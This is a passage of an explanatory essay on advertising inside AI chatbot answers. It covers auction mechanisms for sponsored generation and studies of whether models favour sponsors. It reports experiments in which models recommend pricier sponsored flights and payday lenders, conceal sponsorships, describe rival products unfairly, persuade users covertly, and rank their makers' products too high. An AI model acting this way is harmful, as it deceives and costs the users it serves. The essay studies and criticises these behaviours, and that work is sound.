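The language model writes the segment around the winning ad, and the advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have won with the same random draw.

In one test, a user asked for books similar to *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The advertisers BookHaven and Velora both bid 3, but BookHaven had a relevance of 0.87 and won 54 percent of the time, while Velora had a relevance of 0.36 and won 22 percent. Over 500 runs, holding a separate auction for each of three sentences raised more revenue than a single auction for the whole passage (0.371 against 0.238 on a normalised scale). The single auction produced text slightly closer to an ad-free answer, with a similarity of 0.715 against 0.700.

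Relevance is the user's only protection in this design, and a high enough bid can make up for low relevance. Every segment must also carry an ad. In one sample answer, the model recommends the novel *The Help* and then praises a computer chip maker in the same sentence.

### MOSAIC: bidding on whole answers

Soumalias and colleagues' own design, MOSAIC, lets sponsors bid on complete answers. It starts from a *reference model*, which answers as the assistant would without sponsors. The operator wants to maximise the sponsors' expected total value, minus τ times a measure of how far the odds have moved from the reference model's. (The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities.) The best odds for this purpose are

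π*(y | x) = (1/Z(x)) × π_ref(y | x) × exp((1/τ) × Σ_i r_i(x, y)).

Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives answer y to question x, r_i(x, y) is what that answer is worth to sponsor i, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger τ keeps the probabilities closer to the reference model's and gives sponsors less influence, so τ works much like the welfare weight *a*.

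Nobody can list every possible answer, so MOSAIC uses a sample:

1. The operator generates some candidate answers, either with the reference model or with the same model under an instruction to mention the sponsors.
2. Each sponsor reports what each candidate is worth to it, and the operator adds up the reports.
3. The operator gives each candidate a weight of exp(total/τ). If the instruction made a candidate ten times more likely than it would have been, the operator divides its weight by ten.
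4. The operator draws one candidate, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and shows it to the user.
5. Each sponsor pays an amount that leaves it, on average, with exactly what its participation added to the operator's objective.

The last step gives sponsors a reason to be honest, because a sponsor does best only by helping the operator find the best odds. The Groves-Clarke mechanism uses the same principle, but it guarantees honesty only if the operator finds the exact optimum, which is impractical for text. MOSAIC's payments work with any set of candidates.

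### Two sponsors and three answers

Suppose a user asks how to get from London to Edinburgh, and only three answers are possible. One compares the train and the plane, one recommends the train, and one recommends the plane. A train company gains 1 cent if the answer recommends the train, and an airline gains 2 cents if the answer recommends the plane. The value of τ is 1 cent.

| Who bids | Comparison | Train | Plane |
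|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Only the airline | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| Both | 28% | 38% | 34% |

When both sponsors bid, the comparison has a weight of 0.6, the train answer 0.3 × e, or 0.82, and the plane answer 0.1 × e², or 0.74. Dividing each weight by the total, 2.15, gives the last row. Both sponsors' answers become more likely, and the comparison, which nobody pays for, becomes less likely.

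The next table gives the airline's results if it reports different values while the train company stays honest.

| The airline reports | Chance of the plane answer | Airline's average payment | What the airline keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 16% | 0.05 cents | 0.27 cents |
| 2 cents (the truth) | 34% | 0.33 cents | 0.35 cents |
| 3 cents | 59% | 0.94 cents | 0.23 cents |

Each extra recommendation is worth 2 cents to the airline. It costs about 1.5 cents if the airline raises its report from 1 cent to 2, and about 2.5 cents if the airline raises its report from 2 cents to 3.

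The train company ends up with 0.27 cents after paying, but it would have had 0.30 if nobody could bid. It still has to bid because it would get only 0.18 if the airline bid alone. Lobbies can face the same dilemma when they pay to cancel out each other's influence.

Soumalias and colleagues tested MOSAIC with Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta, on 50 questions with two invented sponsors each, running each question 25 times. When the model had instructions to mention the sponsors, 20 candidate answers were almost enough to match the ideal odds. The procedure took about as much computing as five ordinary answers. Without those instructions, the candidates rarely named a sponsor, and the sponsors gained nothing.

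Truthful bidding doesn't guarantee an accurate answer. One sponsor in the tests, InstaTune, described itself as selling musical instruments and learning aids, but the answer attributed "apps, software, and games" to it, which weren't in the description.

### Training a model on bids

Writing the bids into a model's instructions doesn't work well, though it would be simpler than generating many candidates. According to *LERA* (2026), a design for inserting one ad into a chatbot's answer, models without special training follow numerical bids poorly.

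Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Auction*, train the model to respond to bids. During training, the model receives the question, a user profile, the ads and the bids, and writes several answers. A second model predicts how many clicks each ad in an answer would get. The answer's score is the sum of each ad's bid times its predicted clicks, minus penalties for too many ads and formatting errors. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely but limits how far the model moves from its original behaviour. Once trained, the model needs to write only one answer per question.

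Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, and tested it with 100 real ads on 3,000 questions from simulated users. Revenue per question was 60.3 percent higher than with MOSAIC (170.86 against 106.56), and the answers had fewer ads (2.44 on average, against 3.33).

These simulated users clicked on 76 percent of the trained model's ads and 44 percent of the untrained model's, both far more than real users would. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation can't replace real feedback. The average price per click was 91.84, although bids in training were spread evenly from 1 to 100, so the model seems to have learned to feature mostly the highest bidders. The score also counts a click on a bad product as a success.

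### Selling neurons from a price list

Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions*, change the model's internal activity instead of editing the text. They first look for neurons, individual units in the network, that make a particular brand name more likely but have little effect on competing brands. While the model writes an answer, they double the activity of some of these neurons. The operator sells this amplification from a menu that lists a price for each number of neurons.

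In a menu auction, the bidders write the menus and the agent chooses from them. Here, the operator writes a menu of priced options for each sponsor, and the sponsor gets the option that suits it best. The prices on a sponsor's menu depend on the other sponsors' bids, not its own, so it can't lower them by misstating how much it values a click.

In one example, a user wants to donate after seeing news of a humanitarian crisis, and the Red Cross and UNICEF are the sponsors. Each sponsor's value lies between 0 and 1, and prices are on the same scale. If the operator amplifies no neurons, the answer mentions the Red Cross briefly. At a price of 0.372, the operator amplifies 200 neurons, and the answer adds details and a link to the Red Cross website. At 0.4191, it amplifies 700, and the Red Cross appears much earlier in the answer.

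Yun and colleagues tested the method on 100 pairs of brands with Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-8B and Llama-3-8B. Amplifying more of a brand's neurons led to more mentions of it, and its own neurons had a larger effect than its rival's. Tripling the activity instead of doubling it often made Qwen3-4B repeat brand names over and over.

The operator sets its prices to maximise revenue plus a user-experience score multiplied by a weight, w_user. Raising the weight improved the score and reduced revenue, in one case to zero. But another language model assigns this score based on the answer's relevance and coherence, so a fluent answer that steers a donor to the less effective charity could score very well.

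### Letting unsponsored text compete

Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, give unsponsored text a place in the auction. The operator assigns it a value that rises with its relevance to the question, and an ad can enter only if the advertiser bids at least

(value of the unsponsored text) / (relevance of the ad).

In the paper's main test, a user asks what to visit in Hawaii. The unsponsored text has a relevance of 0.80, so its value is 2 × 0.80^0.8, or about 1.67. The table applies this formula to the advertisers in the test, first with the constant 2 and then with 1.

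| Advertiser | Relevance | Bid | Lowest accepted bid | Lowest accepted bid if the constant is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SunWing Airlines | 0.62 | 3 | 2.70 | 1.35 |
| TropicStay | 0.67 | 3 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| WanderBite | 0.61 | 2 | 2.74 | 1.37 |
| NovaSkin | 0.49 | 2 | 3.41 | 1.71 |
| GridPower | 0.59 | 1 | 2.84 | 1.42 |

Only the airline and TropicStay, which offers lodging, pass the test. Hajiaghayi and colleagues' auction has no such minimum, and a sample answer from it interrupts the travel advice to recommend NovaSkin's skin care. But Han and Dai chose the constant themselves, and NovaSkin would pass if it were halved.

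Over 100 runs, the new auction for single sentences placed an average of 2.15 ads in a three-sentence answer, compared with 3 in the older auction. Revenue per ad rose from 1.13 to 1.64, and the answers were closer to ad-free ones. Multiplying revenue per ad by the number of ads suggests that total revenue rose only slightly in this version, from about 3.4 to 3.5. By the same calculation, it fell from about 3.2 to 2.7 when no ad could appear twice, and from about 2.6 to 2.1 when one auction covered the whole answer. Protecting users would therefore probably reduce the operator's revenue somewhat.

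### Honesty by rule or by equilibrium

The designs differ from a menu auction in what sponsors bid on, what they pay and how the user's interest enters.

| Design | What a sponsor submits | What it pays | What represents the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu auction | An offer for each decision | Its own offer for the chosen decision | The agent's own preferences |
| Token auction (2023) | One bid and a language model | A second-price payment | Nothing |
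| Segment auction | A bid per click | The lowest bid that would have won | The ad's relevance |
| MOSAIC | A value for each candidate answer | The cost of its presence to the others and the operator | Closeness to the reference model |
| LLM-Auction | A bid per click | Its own bid | Closeness to the original model and a limit on ads |
| Neuron Auctions | Its value for a click | A price from the operator's menu | A score for relevance and coherence |
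| Quality-preserving auction | A bid per click | A price that rewards honest bids | The value of unsponsored text |

MOSAIC is the closest to Bernheim and Whinston's theory. If each possible set of odds in the Edinburgh example counts as one action, the truthful equilibrium of a menu auction gives the same odds and average payments as MOSAIC. But the menu auction may also have wasteful equilibria, and the truthful one is hard to work out. In MOSAIC, a sponsor does best by reporting its true values whatever the others do, so it doesn't need to know anything about the other sponsors.

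If the operator adopts a rule of this kind, the premise that sponsors bid truthfully is therefore easier to defend for an assistant than for a tariff. The operator can write its billing formula into software, whereas a government can't credibly announce one for its donors. Sponsors still have to trust the operator to apply the formula correctly, since they can't see the reference model's odds or the other bids.

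Even with an honest operator, sponsors could gain by agreeing to lie. If the airline in the example reported 1.3 cents and the train company 0.5, the airline would keep 0.38 cents instead of 0.35 and the train company 0.31 instead of 0.27. The user would also benefit, because the chance of getting the comparison would rise from 28 to 41 percent. But each company would gain by reporting truthfully on its own, so they would need a way to enforce the deal, such as an agency that bids for both.

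LLM-Auction doesn't make honest bidding optimal for every sponsor. Each sponsor pays its own bid for every click, because the payments that would make honesty optimal take a lot of computation. A sponsor that wants to maximise profit then bids less than a click is worth to it. Bidders in a menu auction also pay what they offer, but a bidder with a truthful schedule subtracts the same amount from its value for every decision. A lower bid per click instead shrinks all the sponsor's offers in proportion, so the differences between them understate how much more one answer is worth to it than another. Bernheim and Whinston's efficiency theorem therefore doesn't apply. Zhao and colleagues do prove that honest bidding is best for sponsors that want as many clicks or sales as possible and only need to meet a target return on their spending.

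### What a tunable user term leaves unprotected

The proofs of honesty don't restrict how much weight the operator gives to users. If τ in the Edinburgh example falls from 1 cent to half a cent, the chance of the plane answer rises from 34 to 66 percent, and the chance of the comparison falls from 28 to 7 percent. The sponsors would still report honestly, and the payments would still work as designed.

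The stand-ins for users' welfare are also crude. MOSAIC penalizes two answers equally if the reference model gives them the same low probability, even if one adds a harmless brand name and the other leaves out a safety warning. If the reference model is biased, staying close to it preserves the bias. Han and Dai measure quality by similarity to an ad-free answer, which has the same weakness.

Several designs guarantee that an honest sponsor won't lose on average by taking part, and MOSAIC comes close. Users get no guarantee that they will be at least as well off as they would be without sponsors. One could require the operator to limit users' expected loss, but that would need a measure of loss that doesn't depend on clicks or fluency.

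A setting like τ is easier to audit than a government's *a* because it is a number in a program. An auditor could ask to see it and check that the operator doesn't change it, but would also need to examine the reference model.

### Research without a known product

As Qiu and Mei note, no operator is known to use such an auction inside its answers. Zhao and colleagues write that the industry attaches separate ads to answers, for example in fixed slots, and that there are no public records of answers with built-in ads.

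Companies with large advertising businesses have taken an interest, though. Most of the researchers behind the 2023 token auction worked at Google, and Zhao and colleagues work for Alibaba's shopping platforms. Research also continued to expand in 2026. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* proposes an auction in which a higher bid buys more attempts at an effective answer, and *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* extends bidding over generated content to images.

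An open auction would be difficult to keep secret because many advertisers would have to know how to bid. A private agreement with a single sponsor would be much easier to hide and would not need an auction mechanism.

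## How language models treat users when told to favour a sponsor

One sentence in an assistant's system instructions could be enough to carry out a private deal with a sponsor. The deal would be worth the sponsor's money only if the language model followed that instruction when doing so left the user worse off. Researchers have tested whether models do this and whether people notice.

### Seven conflicts and a flight to Mumbai

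Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models from seven families: Grok, GPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama. They started from American rules on deceptive advertising and from the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, which ask speakers to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. A sponsor's money can give a company reasons to violate each of them. Wu and colleagues list seven ways in which an assistant could put the company ahead of the user:

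1. It recommends an expensive sponsored product over an equally good cheap one.
2. It brings up a sponsor when the user has already chosen another seller.
3. It uses lies or flowery language to promote the sponsored product.
4. It doesn't mention the sponsorship.
5. It hides a flaw in the sponsored product, such as a high price.
6. It recommends a sponsor's service for a task it could do itself.
7. It recommends a sponsored service that is likely to harm the user.

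Most of the tests took place on an imaginary flight-booking website. In each trial, the researchers chose three airlines at random as sponsors and gave the model two similar flights from New York to Mumbai. The sponsor's flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $699. The researchers either asked the model to "prioritize displaying flights from" the sponsors, asked it to "guide customers towards purchasing" the sponsors' flights, or told it that company guidelines "recommend that you favour" the sponsors. All three wordings encouraged the model to favour sponsors without requiring it, and the choice of wording made no significant difference.

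Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Wu and colleagues describe this flight as almost twice as expensive, but their price ranges imply that it cost between 1.7 and 3 times as much, typically about $750 more. Because they chose the sponsors at random, a model's preference for particular airlines can't explain the result.

The table compares four of the models. The second column averages over richer and poorer customers and over the levels of reasoning tested.

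| Model | Recommends the sponsored flight | Interrupts a booking to suggest it | Adds a sponsor to a solved maths problem | Recommends a sponsored payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 47% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 0% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 39% | Over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 74% | 25% | 0–1% |

GPT-5.1's interruption rate reached 94 percent when the model reasoned first and the customer seemed poor. The figures for Claude 4.5 Opus are less certain because the paper's text gives interruption rates of 28 and 50 percent, while its detailed results give 56 and 69 percent for the same cases.

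A model that protects users in one situation may not protect them in another. GPT-5.1 never advertised a study service after solving a maths problem, but it usually recommended payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the lenders, but it often interrupted bookings to promote a sponsor.

The payday-loan result is the most worrying, because the models were instructed to promote the lenders only when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Users in these trials were, for example, short of rent or unable to afford a brother's insulin. *Just Ask for a Table*, which repeated the experiments on twelve models, found the same problem in 958 of 1,000 trials with open models and in all 200 trials with two OpenAI models. These counts include any reply that names a lender or a payday loan, even to warn against it. The researchers judged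 such miscounts rare, but checked only 30 replies.

### What the models wrote

Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers when models interrupted a booking, but they did find bias in how the flights were presented. Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one in about 96 percent of its interruptions, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so in at most 4 percent. Because sponsors were chosen at random, impartial descriptions would favour the sponsored flight at most half the time.

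On average, models left out the price in 21 percent of interruptions and the sponsorship in 65 percent. But these rates depend on the judgments of another language model. *Just Ask for a Table* gave the same 1,000 replies to three judges. Two found concealed sponsorship in about a third of the replies, and the other found it in only 5 percent. Their estimates of how often models had recommended the sponsored flight also varied, at 47, 65 and 71 percent. Small differences between models therefore mean little, though a gap like the one between Grok and Claude is harder to dismiss.

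### Wealth, commissions and reasoning

Wu and colleagues described some customers as neurosurgeons or law-firm attorneys, and others as warehouse workers or single parents. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64 percent of the richer customers and 49 percent of the poorer ones. But the two groups differed in more than wealth. For example, the richer customers were travelling to a concert or on holiday, while the poorer ones had urgent family or work problems.

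A follow-up stated the customer's wealth directly, and most models still took it into account. When *Just Ask for a Table* repeated this test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model recommended the sponsored flight about 70 percent of the time to customers with $5,000 and about 90 percent of the time to those with $200,000. Losing $750 hurts a surgeon less than a warehouse worker, so an assistant that weighed the customer's loss against the company's gain would also steer richer customers more, and the difference isn't necessarily unfair to them.

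The size of the commission had much less effect. Raising it from 1 to 20 percent changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate by only a few percentage points, and Wu and colleagues found that models generally responded less consistently to commissions than to customers' wealth. Yet the size of the commission should matter a great deal to an operator. On a $1,350 ticket, the increase raises the commission from $13.50 to $270, while the customer loses about $750 either way. An operator would accept the larger commission if its welfare weight *a* were below 0.36, but the smaller one only if *a* were below 0.018.

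An operator can tell a model to favour a sponsor and state the payment, but the model won't necessarily weigh that payment as the operator would. To sell influence in varying amounts, an operator would need a more precise method, such as an auction design that gives each possible answer a weight or trains the model on bids.

Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, widened the gap in sponsored recommendations between richer and poorer customers. The rate rose by 17.5 percentage points for richer customers and fell by 9 points for poorer ones, though the fall was not statistically significant. One exception was Claude 4.5 Opus, which never recommended the sponsored flight to richer customers when it used extended reasoning. More capable models did not reliably treat customers better. Larger or newer models favoured sponsors less in the Claude, Gemini and GPT families,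 but more in the other four.

### Telling the model whose side to take

Wu and colleagues also added a sentence telling the model to act only for the customer, only for the website, or equally for both. Most models shifted in the intended direction, but many still recommended the sponsored flight to some customers when told to serve only them. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often in nearly every case, frequently over 90 percent of the time, even when told to serve only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning recommended it much less often, whichever side the instruction favoured. An operator would therefore have to test each model to know how an instruction affects it.

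Users can give instructions too. In *Just Ask for a Table*, the request for a comparison table that worked well also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction alone was nearly as effective, cutting the average rate in ten open models from 47 to 2.4 percent, so the table itself may have contributed little. Asking the model to act as an independent travel adviser only cut the rate to 20 percent.

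### Do people notice?

An early experiment, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), showed that a shopping assistant built on GPT-4 could influence people's choices. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues then gave 179 participants a chatbot whose answers contained no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. About 49 percent did not notice any ads even when the screen carried a disclosure, and very few people clicked on the disclosure.

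Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, but found the practice manipulative and intrusive once they knew about the ads. Similarly, in a survey of 48 people in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 65 percent called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4 percent called them acceptable. People may object to such ads in principle and still prefer the answers that contain them, which gives an operator a reason not to label them.

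The most informative experiment is by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 American readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. A random fifth of the books were sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page and the rest talked to one of five recent language models. The detection score below is the average share of correct answers when participants named the books they thought the system had promoted, with a score of zero for those who had noticed no bias.

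| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

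What the model wrote had a large effect, similar across all five models, while the chat format and the position of the sponsored books made little difference. In the ordinary persuasion condition, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. The models also described the other books flatly or added caveats about them, and users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the models did this more. Outright false claims were rare, so fact-checking an answer would miss most of the bias.

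Telling the model to hide its intent roughly halved both its influence and the detection score. In the ordinary persuasion condition, sponsored choices were 41 percentage points above the 20 percent expected by chance, or 2.3 points per point of detection. In the covert condition, they were 21 points above chance, or 2.2 per point of detection. By this measure, hiding intent benefits an operator only if the damage from being noticed grows faster than the number of people who notice.

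### Do labels help?

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to show that labels do nothing, since its results are compatible with a reduction of about 12 points. The labelled and unlabelled groups also took part about three weeks apart. The detection score of 35.1 percent may understate how many people saw the labels, because someone who regarded a labelled book as ordinary advertising might not have reported bias.

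More specific disclosure may work better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a political policy. Without disclosure, the conversation moved people's views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A label saying the content was AI-generated made no meaningful difference, because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. A card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim, reduced the shift to 6.3 points.

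Salvi and colleagues also warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products, so knowing the aim may not be enough to make people more critical. People may have become more critical because they saw the actual instructions, especially the order to conceal them. But opinions about policy differ from choices between books, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test the parts of the card separately. People may also pay less attention to such a card after seeing it many times.

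People can also trust a system less and still follow it. In an experiment with 2,610 participants, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings about chatbots that flatter their users. The more explicit warnings slightly reduced participants' trust in the chatbot but did not reduce its influence on them.

### Bias without a sponsor

Models may also favour their own makers' products when nobody has paid. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI systems for tasks such as coding and mathematics, then compared the rankings with the systems' benchmark results. On average, the models placed their own makers' products 0.2 positions too high, or one extra place in every five rankings. OpenAI's models had the strongest bias.

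This is a small effect, and benchmarks are an imperfect guide to which system is best. The audit also doesn't show whether a company intended the bias or it arose from the training data. A related bias favours the whole AI industry. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models repeatedly put AI first when people asked what to study or invest in.

Well-known brands have a larger advantage. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) gave three models lists of skincare products with one real brand and nine invented ones. Impartial choices would have given each product about 10 percent of the recommendations, but in the basic test the models never recommended an invented brand. This is not necessarily bad advice, since a cautious human adviser might also avoid unknown brands. But a small seller may have to pay for attention that a famous rival gets for free.

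### From test instructions to live assistants

Wu and colleagues wrote the instructions they gave the models, so their results are not evidence that any company gives its assistant such instructions. Some operators say they keep ads separate from answers. A model that favours an airline because the website's operator told it to is following instructions, as a human travel agent might, so the high rates do not show a hidden loyalty to sponsors.

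The premise that an operator can steer answers depends on models complying, and the evidence that they do is strong. One sentence was enough to change most models' recommendations. An operator could probably steer a model further by training it or changing its internal activity, but Wu and colleagues did not test either method.

This resistance protects users from some operators more than others. The imaginary website used another company's model, so it had no control over the model's reluctance to recommend payday lenders. A company that trains the model and runs the assistant could train that reluctance away. Claude 4.5 Opus's refusals therefore protect users from websites that use Claude better than they would protect users from Anthropic, if Anthropic decided to sell recommendations.

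The exact rates are already out of date. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr were using a version of GPT-5.6 by July 2026. An update can also change a model's behaviour without changing its name. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight about 71 percent of the time in the original study's regression estimates but 45 percent in the replication. Changes to the model may explain the difference.

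### The size of the loss and the chance of noticing it

A customer who always followed Grok 4.1 Fast's advice would lose about $620 per booking on average, or 83 percent of the $750 price gap. With Claude 4.5 Opus, the loss would be about $210. Wu and colleagues did not test whether real customers would follow the advice, and some would compare prices first.

The readers in the book experiment seem to have lost much less. After choosing a book, they could keep it or take $1. Between 30 and 39 percent kept it, and the conditions did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had created genuine conviction. Another explanation may be that sponsored books were on average as good as the others, so readers lost little by choosing one. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion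 conditions and about 1 point on the search page.

If users noticed only 17.9 percent of what they lost, matching the detection score for ordinary persuasion, an operator that cared only about keeping its users would act as if a welfare weight of 2.5 were about 0.45. Even with the score from the labelled condition, the effective weight would be only about 0.88.

This is a rough guide, because the score measures whether people could identify promoted books in a single session, not how large a loss they would notice over months of use. People are probably more likely to discover a large loss than a small one. A traveller may later see the cheaper flight on another website. Someone who takes out a payday loan will notice the cost, but may not connect it to a sponsor's deal with the assistant that recommended the lender.

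## Promises and laws that separate payment from answers

A menu auction needs payments that depend on the decision. If an operator earned the same amount whatever its assistant answered, sponsors would have nothing to bid for, even if the operator could easily steer the answers. Several operators sell companies advertising space near the answer but promise that the money doesn't affect the answer itself.

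### OpenAI's promise

ChatGPT is the best-documented case. In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to Deda's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (2026). He changed his mind, and on 16 January 2026 the company announced that it would test ads. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles:

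1. *Mission alignment*: advertising should help make AI more accessible.
2. *Answer independence*: ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and they are separate and clearly labelled.
3. *Conversation privacy*: OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and doesn't sell them users' data.
4. *Choice and control*: users can turn off personalised ads, and there will always be a way to avoid ads altogether.
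5. *Long-term value*: OpenAI doesn't try to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT, and it puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue.

The US test began on 9 February, for logged-in adults on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. By 21 October, OpenAI was selling ads in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) cites a report that the company was on course for $2.5 billion of booked ad revenue in 2026. Its ads were earning at an annual rate of $1 billion at the end of August, so the $2.5 billion figure presumably depends on very fast growth or includes campaigns that had not yet run.

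The promise about answers stayed the same, but some of the rules around it changed. The table compares the January and February announcements with OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* as it stood in October, and with the formats the company was testing by then.

| | Early 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Do ads influence answers? | No | No |
| Which ad comes first? | The most relevant | Depends on relevance, bids and other factors |
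| Sensitive topics without ads | Health, mental health, politics | Personal health, mental health, politics |
| Formats | A sponsored unit below the answer | Also image ads and chats with sponsors' AI agents, both in tests |

The word "personal" matters in practice. In AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, an OpenAI engineer says that someone discussing their own mental health should see no ads, while someone learning about mental illness might. Deda, who works for a company that sells search-tracking software, put 50,006 commercial questions to ChatGPT in July. Ads appeared on 28.69 percent of the healthcare questions, compared with 2.64 percent in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Many of these questions may have been about products rather than symptoms, so the figure doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its rule. But it is much higher than the original promise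 to keep ads away from health would suggest.

### What other operators promise

Anthropic has made the strictest commitment. According to Qiu and Mei, it says Claude will have no sponsored links beside conversations, no influence from advertisers and no product placements that users didn't ask for. Microsoft sells ads in Copilot but keeps them apart from the unpaid response and briefly explains why each ad is relevant. In some markets, Google allows ads inside AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, as well as above and below them. In late 2025, Google said its Gemini assistant would stay free of ads, according to PPC Land (2026).

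Perplexity, an AI search company, started selling sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024 and said that the money didn't affect its answers. It later began phasing out ads. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the content and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. This lets Meta earn money from the conversations without showing ads in them. Elon Musk departed most clearly from keeping answers independent of payment when he told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from xAI's Grok.

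### Revenue can depend on answers anyway

An operator can keep ads out of its answers and still earn more from some answers than from others. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that most ChatGPT ad campaigns now pay by the click or aim for a result such as a sale. Suppose a hotel company pays $2 a click. If 1 percent of users click its ad below an answer about saving money, and 2 percent click it below an answer that suggests a weekend away, OpenAI earns an average of 2 cents from the first answer and 4 cents from the second. The hotel company's offer works like a contribution schedule because it makes the second answer worth more to OpenAI, even though the company never asked for that answer.

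OpenAI has therefore promised to ignore a difference in revenue when it chooses answers, which is harder than choosing them when revenue doesn't differ. In the menu auction's terms, it has promised to act as if *a*, the weight it places on welfare, were infinite.

The technical arrangements help because ChatGPT can't see the ads by default, so it can't adapt an answer to the ad below it. The ad system reads the conversation, including ChatGPT's answers if the user has personalised ads turned on, but OpenAI says information doesn't flow from the ad system to ChatGPT. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) adds that an outage in the ad system doesn't delay a reply.

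None of this controls how the company chooses between two versions of its language model. If users like both equally but one mentions products more often and brings in more ad revenue, a manager who sees the revenue figures has a reason to release that one. There is no evidence that OpenAI has chosen a model for this reason. The company could guard against it by keeping revenue figures from the people who train and select the model, much as some newspapers separate reporters from advertising sales staff.

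This kind of pressure would favour commercial answers in general more than any one brand, but some brands dominate their category. In Deda's sample, Booking.com had 63 percent of the travel ads and the meal company Hungryroot had 80 percent of the food ads. Reuter and Zitzewitz found that magazines that depended heavily on advertising from fund companies favoured those advertisers. OpenAI has so many advertisers that it probably doesn't depend on any one of them, though losing the main advertiser in a category could still be costly.

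### What money can openly buy

Advertisers can still pay to influence decisions around the answer, starting with which ad appears. A separate language model, which OpenAI calls the orchestrator, summarises the conversation and looks for ads that might help the user. According to AdExchanger, it considers what advertisers would pay only after confirming that an ad has value for the user. It may also show no ad, which OpenAI counts as a success, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. Deda found that about one in seven ads in July was no more closely related to the question than a randomly chosen ad would have been. Someone who asked about dating apps, for example, saw an ad for a clothing shop.

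In September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which let a user click on an ad and chat with an AI agent that works for the advertiser. CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads* reports that these agents are labelled and separate from the original chat. The furniture retailer Wayfair is taking part in the test, according to Digiday's *OpenAI's next ChatGPT ad format*.

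This keeps the promise about ChatGPT's own answers, but it allows sponsors to use a chatbot instructed to persuade, the most effective method in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment. A user who clicks on Wayfair's ad at least knows whose agent it is, like a customer who walks into a shop. The risk is greater if sharing an app with ChatGPT leads people to extend their trust in it to the sponsor's chatbot.

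Commissions on purchases can also link payment to answers. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee on each sale. It said that products with this checkout got no preference in the results. But if several merchants sold the same product, enabling the checkout would be a factor in how they were ranked. A merchant could therefore improve its position by enabling a checkout that earned OpenAI a fee.

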